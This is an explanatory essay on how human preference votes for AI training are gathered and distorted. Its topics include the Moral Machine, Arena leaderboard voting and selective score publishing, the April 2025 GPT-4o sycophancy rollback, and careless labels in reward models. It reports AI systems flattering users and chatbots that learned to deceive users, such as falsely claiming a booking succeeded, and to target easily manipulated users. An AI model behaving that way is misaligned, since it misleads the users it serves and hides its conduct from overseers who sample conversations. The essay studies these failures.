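About 70% of the players were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had gone to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match the census on age, gender, income and education, only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed noticeably. Reweighting assumes that, for example, the older women who played think like the older women who didn't. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as "the final word on societal preferences".

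They also checked whether the interface affected the answers. Preferences were similar from the first dilemma to the thirteenth, and for outcomes on the left and right of the screen. Phones showed only one outcome at a time, which changed the size of some preferences but not their direction. The written descriptions of the dilemmas made more of a difference. The site hid them behind a button to spare people the effort of reading, and those who opened them showed stronger preferences. Some visitors may not have recognized the small icons, in which case the results understate how strongly people feel. Or perhaps the people who clicked the button were more careful to begin with.

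The summary at the end could also have changed people's choices. Someone who has just learned that they sacrificed old men most often might spare them more often in the next round. But when Awad and colleagues used only each person's first complete session, the preferences were about the same in strength and direction. This can't rule out an effect on people who came because a friend had shared a result, since they already knew that the site would summarize their moral choices. To measure that effect, the researchers would have had to promise a summary to only a random subset of visitors.

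### What happened when people could choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this limit affected people's answers, with 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. They asked separate questions about age, gender and six other factors. Some participants, chosen at random, got two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

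When participants had only two options, 87.7% saved women, but when a third option allowed equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. Because participants were randomly assigned, the extra option very likely caused the difference. The result also shows that people who favour equality don't necessarily choose at random when that option is missing. If the 97.9% had chosen at random and everyone else had saved women, only 51% of the forced choices would have saved women.

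Both answers can be sincere. A person may believe that carmakers should ignore gender and still save the woman if forced to choose. The forced choice shows which way people lean under pressure. The longer menu shows what policy they would support, which is arguably more relevant to programming a car because a car need not detect gender. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a version of the site that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want cars to treat pedestrians differently by race.

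The same problem can arise when developers train a model on forced choices. If 87.7% of responses favor saving women, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of about 2, so a reward model would learn a strong preference for saving women. If the interface had included an option to treat men and women equally, almost every label would have been a tie.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues accept that their players could not explicitly ask for equality, but point out that players could have ignored age by deciding on other grounds. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. They also object to the wording of the new option. The first two options mention killing, whereas the third is to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". An equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately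 kill children and elderly people", which fewer people would probably choose.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), social status (84.7%) and fitness. Opinion was more divided about lawbreakers, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, which Awad and colleagues attribute to the less flattering wording. But the second study also recruited different people, through Mechanical Turk, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

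The best evidence in the reply comes from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with nine sliders, one per factor, and centre a slider to show that its factor should not matter. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, which agrees with Bigman and Gray. It was also the most common for social status, although the same players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. For age, most players still leaned towards saving the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen equal treatment.

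The sliders may exaggerate the preference for the young, because each one started at the position the site had estimated from the player's own dilemmas, and people tend to accept answers filled in for them. Eckman and colleagues describe this tendency in surveys, where respondents who see their previous answer often say that it still applies, and in labelling, where people fail to correct wrong suggestions. Awad and colleagues still found the preference for the young when they counted only players who had moved that slider, but a player can move a slider and still stop short of the middle. Starting the sliders in the middle for half of the players would have shown whether the starting position affected the results.

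### Whether people make the same moral choice twice

When a site records one click per question, the data don't show whether the person would click the same way tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) studied this with another choice between lives. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants read about pairs of patients who needed a kidney and decided who should get the only one available. Six of the 60 pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

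In the larger of two studies, all but five of the 52 participants changed an answer at least once. Participants made their usual choice more than 99% of the time when one patient had an obvious claim, but 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial cases. In those cases, a single click would have differed from a person's usual choice about 13% of the time.

Few of these changes were accidental. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either. In the controversial cases, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds) than when they kept to it (9 to 10 seconds). They changed their minds most when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims to the kidney.

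Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and again did so more often in harder cases. Simple AI models trained on the answers made less accurate predictions for people who often changed theirs. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

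The researchers argue that an AI system should follow a person's changed answer if they have reconsidered, but not if they are tired. The two look much the same in a record of clicks. It is also impossible to tell from clicks whether an answer was a close call or a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone who has no view. A person in either of those positions might have pressed "unsure" if the screen had offered it.

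These studies suggest that a timer or a confirmation window would not make close calls much more stable. Asking the same question twice would at least show which calls are close, though it would make an already dull task more tedious. The studies don't show that quick voting is harmless, because nobody hurried the participants, and difficulty probably explains both why some cases take longer and why answers to them change more often.

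### Changing the answer without changing the values

When a moral choice is hard, the interface can influence the answer. But if people answer differently on two versions of a page, researchers usually can't tell whether the page changed their values or only how they expressed them. In their driving-game experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem by first teaching everyone the same rewards.

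The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two rules for comparing short clips of driving. The first rule adds up the rewards within each clip. The second, known as regret, measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, each move subtracts a point and each coin adds one. In clip A, the car drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the goal. A scores −1 and B scores −3, so the first rule favours A. But A leaves the car 13 moves from the goal and B leaves it only seven, so even with perfect driving from there, A would finish four points behind B. The second rule therefore favours B. Someone who fully understands the rewards could defend either choice.

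| What the researchers changed | People per version | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score under one of the rules | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either rule |
| Taught people to apply one of the rules | 10 | Clear shift towards either rule |
| Taught the rule in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Clear shift for adding up rewards, none for regret |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small shift for adding up rewards, no clear shift for regret |

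The first intervention worked even though nobody told people to use the figures on the screen. The last intervention reworded the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards adding up the rewards. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" moved them slightly towards regret, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to promote a third rule pushed people towards regret instead. A designer who rewords a question can't be sure which way the answers will move.

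The researchers also trained reward models on the choices. Steering people towards the rule that the training method assumed usually produced models that led to better driving, but more consistent answers were not always more useful. People who had learned to add up rewards followed that rule closely, yet the models trained on their choices did worse than those trained on the choices of people who had not learned to do this.

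The groups that tested wording and training were very small. The researchers also discarded every "can't tell" answer, so the results leave out the comparisons that people found hardest. Similar shifts would be hard to notice outside such a game, because nobody knows a rater's true ranking of, for example, two answers about abortion, and a shift there would look like a real opinion.

### One item at a time

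Many quick voting pages show one item per screen. This can help people consider each item, as in the experiment with hateful tweets, but it also makes the previous item influence their judgment more. Eckman and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that a very hateful post makes the next one seem milder, and another study that found order effects in two standard datasets for language models. Showing items in random order, as the Moral Machine did, at least prevents a single order from biasing everyone's answers in the same direction.

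Polis, an online tool for large public consultations, also shows participants one short statement at a time, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements for others to vote on but can't reply to each other. The software then groups people who vote alike and finds statements that different groups support. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. They turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a model on it.

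Polis avoids the main problem with the Moral Machine because participants who think the organizers have missed the point can write new statements. On Polis, somebody would probably have proposed that cars should treat everyone equally. Participants can also press "pass" instead of inventing an opinion, though a pass may mean that they are unsure, indifferent or bored.

The weakness of quick votes is that people can agree with every statement. A participant can support both "The AI should always tell the truth" and "The AI should never upset anyone" without saying which matters more when the two conflict. Yes-or-no formats can also encourage people to agree out of habit, as Eckman and colleagues note. A forced choice reveals priorities better because it makes people give something up.

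Slower methods record more about each person than quick votes do. When OpenAI asked the public in 2025 how its models should behave, more than 1,000 people ranked several possible answers to a prompt and explained their rankings. Interviews can also record doubts and changes of mind that a one-tap vote would miss. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people to talk through decisions about which patient should get a kidney, and several changed their minds as they spoke. Two changed their views on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another began to consider how much a patient could work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Others wanted more information before deciding.

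However, asking for reasons can itself change a person's opinion. Explaining a choice may bring out what a person really cares about, or only what is easy to put into words. The interviews can't show which of the two opinions a person would still hold a month later.

| Method | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine dilemma | Which group people save when several factors conflict | Doubts, reasons and the wish to ignore a factor |
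| Question with an "equal" option | Refusal to favour either group | Which group people would save if they had to choose |
| Slider for each factor | Strength of each preference, including none | How people choose when factors conflict |
| Polis vote | Support for many statements, including participants' own | Priorities, strength of feeling and the reason for a vote |
| Ranking with written reasons | An order of several answers and an explanation | Speed, and people who dislike writing |
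| Interview | Changes of mind and requests for information | Scale and easy comparison between people |

### When a quick vote carries authority

How much these losses matter depends on what developers want from the votes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to review. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that who the raters are gives developers a reason to follow their decision, even if the developers disagree with it.

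Coyne's main example of the first role is OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening makes sense for a company's house style, but removing people who disagree with the organizers would defeat the purpose of a public vote.

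Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and, probably, only if the developers agree to be bound by the result. The Moral Machine met neither condition. Its players were self-selected, which a sample of 2.3 million doesn't correct, and no carmaker had promised to follow their choices. Their clicks are evidence of what a certain part of the public prefers when given two options. Coyne thinks Anthropic's collective constitution probably combines evidence with authority, because the people who choose the principles do so as representatives of a wider public.

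A quick vote can still have authority. Marking a ballot paper takes a few seconds, and nobody asks voters for their reasons or checks that they would vote the same way next week. Instability is a bigger problem when votes serve as evidence of what people think, because an answer that changes from day to day is weak evidence. But voters in an election know what they are deciding, and knowing the purpose can change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people answered differently when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it better norms. A developer who wants evidence of people's ordinary reactions might see this as a distortion, but if the vote is supposed to decide how the system behaves, people are doing what they were invited to do.

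Coyne therefore recommends wording the question to suit the role, using "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" to gather evidence about a community and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" to get a decision. He also recommends collecting different kinds of judgment separately. Judging whether a medicine dose is correct requires evidence from people who know, while a representative vote is better suited to deciding whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

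Forced choices can still be useful as evidence of public values if developers report them as forced choices. They are much harder to defend as a way of making decisions, because the organizers may have left out the most popular option.

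## Votes and thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users

Most people who rate a chatbot's answers are there to fix a spreadsheet, settle an argument or try a new model, not to help decide something, as they would be in a public consultation. This has advantages for preference data, because the prompts are genuine and users know what they wanted. But users get nothing extra for rating carefully, and they usually rate an answer before trying to act on it.

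### What Arena's visitors give and get

Arena lets visitors use AI models for free and vote on their answers. A vote counts towards its public ranking only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names. After revealing the names, the site draws two new models at random. Visitors can also choose two models by name, but votes on those don't affect the ranking. Another option is to chat with a single model, which involves no vote.

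Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. By June it had more than 10 million monthly visitors, over 700 million conversations and over 82 million votes, according to *$100M in eight months*, by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The ratio doesn't measure how often people decline to vote, because many of the conversations may not have offered a vote.

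Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena removes identifying details from conversations and shares some of them in public datasets and in private evaluations for model developers. In an early version of this policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, promised to publish 20% of the votes periodically. Developers could ask for early access to the part of that data that included their own models' answers. A single vote can therefore affect the public ranking, a company's choice between unreleased versions of a model, and the data a company trains on.

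A visitor who votes without reading gets the same free answers and sees the same model names as one who reads every word. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) lists the filters the site used in 2024: two bot detectors, a daily vote limit for each internet address, removal of the most common duplicate prompts, and a check for users with unusual voting patterns. Most of these filters are better at catching bots than real people who vote without reading. The paper shows that deliberate vote rigging, a separate problem, could also get past the filters.

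### What random votes do to the ranking

Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting with a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. They treated the ranking from these votes as correct, replaced some of the votes with random ones, and tracked the ranks of three models, which are shown in the table.

| Model | Original votes | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
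| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%, so the size and direction of the changes probably depended heavily on which votes were changed. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so their places rested on fairly few votes. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of careless voting can reorder the middle of a ranking, but it gives no reason to think that a weak model could reach the top this way.

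Nobody knows how close 10% is to the true figure. Zhao and colleagues found no studies of how a typical Arena visitor behaves and say they cannot estimate the share of careless voters. The original votes, which they treated as correct, presumably include some careless ones too.

The researchers tested whether careless voters could be identified by how often they disagree with everyone else. They recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" and judged qualities such as reasoning, organization and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means that raters always agree and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would predict.

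If committed students agree this little, a visitor who disagrees with the majority about an essay on education may still have read it carefully. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing people's overall rankings of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. But this requires many votes from each person. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, around 70% of votes were the first in their session, although the longest session had 118. To judge most of its voters this way, a site would have to link several visits by each person.

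The students' disagreement is also informative. When two models write equally good answers, honest votes should split roughly evenly, which correctly shows that the models are close. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue against treating such votes as noise. They see a problem only when questions that can't separate the models take the place of questions that can.

### How few votes can change first place

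*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model.

GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first, just ahead of an older version, GPT-4-1106-preview. The older version had lost one comparison to the model in 43rd place and another to the model in 45th. Removing those two defeats moved it into first place. The table gives the results for some of the other rankings in the study, which also covered two sports.

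| Ranking | Who or what decided the winner | Comparisons | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | An AI model | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| ATP tennis | Match result | 278 | 6 (2.2%) |
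| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

These are worst cases. Removing two votes at random from the 57,477 would almost certainly not change the leader. The result means the two versions of GPT-4 were practically level and a few surprising defeats decided their order.

A ranking that changes when a few votes are removed is poor evidence of careless voting. NBA rankings can also be fragile, although games aren't decided by votes. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team. Weak teams sometimes beat strong ones, and a few such games can matter when the leaders are close. An AI judge did find both votes behind the surprising defeats unlike what a typical user would prefer, but a visitor may have had an unusual reason for a sincere choice.

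The ranking from MT-bench was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking from the version with an AI judge was also far sturdier than Chatbot Arena's. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top model may have had a bigger lead.

The findings come from old data. Arena had collected about 2 million votes by October 2024 and now has more than 82 million, and more votes make a ranking more stable if the gaps between models stay the same. Arena also publishes confidence intervals and shows ties where the intervals allow for them, but Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on such intervals could still change when they removed a small share of votes. Such changes matter less for training than for a company that wants to advertise first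 place, because a reward model learns from the size of the gap between two answers, and a tiny gap is still tiny after it changes sign.

### Voters' taste for long and cheerful answers

Some voting patterns don't fade as votes accumulate. In August 2024, the site's operators tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

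P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + βd)))

Here d measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β measures how strongly voters respond to length. The full analysis has similar terms for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. It estimates all the scores and style effects together, so r_A and r_B now describe how well the models would do if their answers had the same style.

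The ranking changed when Arena controlled for style, and Arena found that length mattered far more than formatting. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controlled for emojis and for tone, rated from very negative to very positive. xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The later analysis gave length a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings. If two answers were otherwise equal, one with an advantage of one unit on the normalized length scale would get about 56% of the votes. An answer with the same advantage in headings would get less than 51%.

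These estimates come from ordinary votes, where nobody randomized answer length. A long answer may win because it looks thorough, or because it contains a step the short one left out. If better models tend to write longer answers because they cover more, the correction could underrate them. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing voters the same content at different lengths.

Whether to correct for style at all is debatable, even if the correction is perfect. LMSYS itself accepted that style is part of what people like. It isn't a mistake to prefer a cheerful answer with clear headings, and a developer who wants to please users should know that they prefer it. The correction helps show which model is more capable, but it changes only the ranking. A developer who trains directly on the votes will still teach a model to write long answers.

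In spring 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that it had tuned for this kind of voting. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, said it would add the version Meta had released publicly, and changed its rules.

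### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also benefit from voters' tastes without training on any votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies were testing many private versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the one they chose. They counted 27 from Meta before Llama 4 and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking and believed that these models appeared too rarely.

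Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if all the versions are identical. Suppose chance typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. The best of ten identical versions will then score about 15 points too high on average. On the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

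LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that the two copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary chance. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result is exploiting chance. Arena also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

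The two sides disagree most about how much a company gains from testing multiple versions. One passage of Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected even this to disappear as new visitors voted on the released model. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

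LMArena's estimate is for identical versions, which can differ in score only by luck, and new votes remove that luck. But real versions differ, and LMArena argues that helping a company find its best one is good. Whether it is good depends on what "best" means. If voters like long, cheerful answers, the winner among 27 versions will tend to be long-winded and cheerful, and new votes from similar visitors will confirm the choice. Willison similarly criticized the site's response to the paper for skipping over the incentive to game the ranking.

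Singh and colleagues also tested what companies could gain by training on data from Arena. They trained three copies of a model on data mixtures of the same size, with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using an AI model as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The gains did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

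LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the same as live votes from people. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask without improving in general knowledge. Those questions reflect who the visitors are. Singh and colleagues mention a public set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

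HedgeCo.Net reports that Arena now also evaluates factual accuracy and how well models complete tasks, and that in October 2026 Arena released an "Alignment Index" meant to show how AI departs from human values in real use.

### Careless votes and sincere votes for a pleasing answer

Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether to leave a steady job to open a café. One answer calls the plan inspiring, and the other points out that the rent would use up the user's savings in five months. The database records the same vote from a careless voter who clicks on the first answer because it is on the left as from a voter who reads both, feels encouraged by the first and sincerely prefers it.

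An attention check or randomly swapped positions might deal with the careless voter, but neither would affect the voter who read both answers. That voter's choice is a directional error if the developer wants to know which advice is better, but not if the developer wants to know which answer people enjoy.

Critics of Arena sometimes fail to distinguish the two. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that competes with Arena for customers, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It accuses voters of favouring impressive-looking answers over correct ones, citing a winning answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. A voter could prefer that answer because they didn't read it, or because they read it closely but didn't know the film. The 52% also includes any cases in which Surge's reviewers were wrong or had different tastes, as Zhao and colleagues' students did.

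### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up records less than an Arena vote because the user sees only one answer, so there is no rejected alternative in the data. Developers can still train a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up. Suppose 1,000 people get the discouraging advice about the café, and 20 give it a thumbs-up and 30 a thumbs-down. Another 1,000 get the encouraging advice, and 40 give it a thumbs-up and 10 a thumbs-down. The encouraging answer looks much better, although 95% of each group gave no rating. The ratings also don't reflect whether the café fails a year later, because users won't go back to change them.

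In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding ratings like these to the model's training. The problem was sycophancy, which here means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29) and gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2).

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

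The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

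OpenAI was in a good position to establish all of this, since it concerns the company's own product and procedures, but it was more cautious about the cause. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

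Neither statement describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained the same update without the thumbs ratings, so the ratings may have been the main cause, or a minor one that mattered only in combination with the other changes. OpenAI claimed less than the common account that the model learned flattery from the thumbs-up button.

The A/B test's failure is at least as instructive, because the test measured whether people liked the new version over a short period, which is close to what a thumbs-up measures. If users tend to reward flattery at first, a model that has learned to flatter them will pass this kind of test. There were fewer expert testers and their complaint was vague, but they were judging the model's behaviour and not just whether they enjoyed it.

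OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying new versions early. It said that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong, and it would keep using such feedback but give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

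### Whether people rate flattery more highly

Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users favour agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not.

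People rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants were thinking about a problem that mattered to them, so their preference was probably sincere rather than careless, even though the advice may have left them worse off. The size of the effect could differ for thumbs-up buttons in ordinary products, because the experiments used rating scales and the people who tap those buttons are a smaller and more self-selected group.

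In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in three experiments with 3,285 people, that participants preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by asking users which response is more neutral instead of which they prefer, because many people would pick the same response either way.

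Paid annotators also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so thumbs-up buttons did not create the problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed preference data collected by Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer was preferred. Flattery probably has a stronger effect on users' ratings, though, because a user may be rating praise of their own business plan, while a paid annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question.

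### Training models on users' reactions

Training on user feedback makes users react more favourably. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, which works much like a thumbs-up. They combined this score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and the resulting chatbot got 28% more Love reactions in live tests. The researchers warn that a model can learn to collect reactions without giving better answers, so developers have to balance Love reactions carefully against helpfulness and safety.

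In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from users simulated by another AI model. Some of the chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive the users. For instance, a booking assistant could get a better rating by claiming that a booking had succeeded when it had not.

The most worrying result was that the chatbots learned to recognize users who were easy to manipulate and behaved badly only towards them, even when they made up only 2% of users. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour. The study can't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers designed their scenarios to make manipulation possible, and simulated users may reward it more readily than real people do. But it does show that a small group's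 feedback can shape how a model treats that group, even if most feedback is sensible.

One possible remedy is to ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with chatbots that advised people on what to buy. When feedback came straight after the conversation, the chatbots learned to make customers feel satisfied, even if the product lacked something they needed. The researchers then showed raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for feedback. Chatbots trained on this feedback were more useful to customers.

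The method works best when an outcome is easy to simulate, such as when a customer wants a feature the product lacks. The result of leaving a job or confronting a friend is much harder to predict. A company could instead ask real users a few weeks later how the advice turned out, but it would hear only from those who came back and chose to answer. Users who took bad advice and stopped using the chatbot would be missing from the data.

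## What careless labels do to a reward model

Developers usually cannot tell which labels came from people who had stopped reading, so they train on all of them. The damage to the reward model depends on how many such labels there are, how the careless raters chose, and how close in quality the two answers were.

### How guessing shrinks a preference

Suppose that a share p of careful raters prefer answer A, and that a share e of all labels come from people who guess. Half of the guesses land on A, so its expected share of the labels is:

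(1 − e)p + e/2

In the earlier example, p was 0.70 and e was 0.20, so the share of labels favoring A is 0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66. The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from about 0.85 to 0.66 (it matches the share only by coincidence). A stays ahead unless everyone guesses.

Researchers usually describe this kind of error by its flip rate, the share of labels that are the opposite of what a careful reader would have chosen. Half of all guesses are right by luck, so if 20% of raters guess, the flip rate is only 10%. *ROPO* (2024) proves that flips move the learned preference towards one half in proportion to the flip rate. A reward model that still works with 30% of its labels flipped could therefore still work with 60% of its raters guessing.

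Random errors mostly increase the number of labels developers need. If a fraction e of raters guess, developers need roughly 1/(1 − e)² times as many labels to separate A from B with the same confidence. That is about 1.6 times as many if 20% of raters guess and four times as many if half do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of which had the wrong label. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with perfect labels, though slightly less closely, perhaps because more data was needed for the errors to average out.

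### Why close comparisons reverse first

Now suppose the careless raters always pick the longer answer, and A is better but shorter. None of their labels go to A, so its expected share is only (1 − e)p, or 0.56 with the same figures as before. A loses its lead once e exceeds 1 − 0.5/p.

| Careful raters who prefer A | Score gap with careful raters only | Gap if 20% guess | Gap if 20% pick the longer answer | Careless share that reverses the order |
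|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 29% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.94 | 44% |

Careless labels reverse close comparisons first, because the preferred answer starts with only a small majority. Raters probably also make more errors on these comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the number of correct labels as depending on both the rater's ability and the difference between the answers. Someone who skims may still notice that one answer names the wrong president, but will miss a subtle mistake and may choose by length instead.

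More data does not help when careless raters consistently pick the longer answer. In the first row of the table, if 20% of raters do this, A comes out ahead by luck about one time in ten with 100 labels and almost never with 1,000. If the same 20% guess instead, A comes out ahead about three times in four with 100 labels and 99% of the time with 1,000.

### How length turns into a score

Most pairs in a training set have only one or a few labels, so a reward model has to rely on features of the text that predict labels across many pairs. For example, a training set might contain thousands of pairs in which both answers are equally good but one is longer. If 20% of raters always pick the longer answer and the rest judge carefully and split evenly, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and the best-fitting reward model scores it about 0.41 points higher. The model may then give similar credit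 to long answers elsewhere, even when the extra length is padding.

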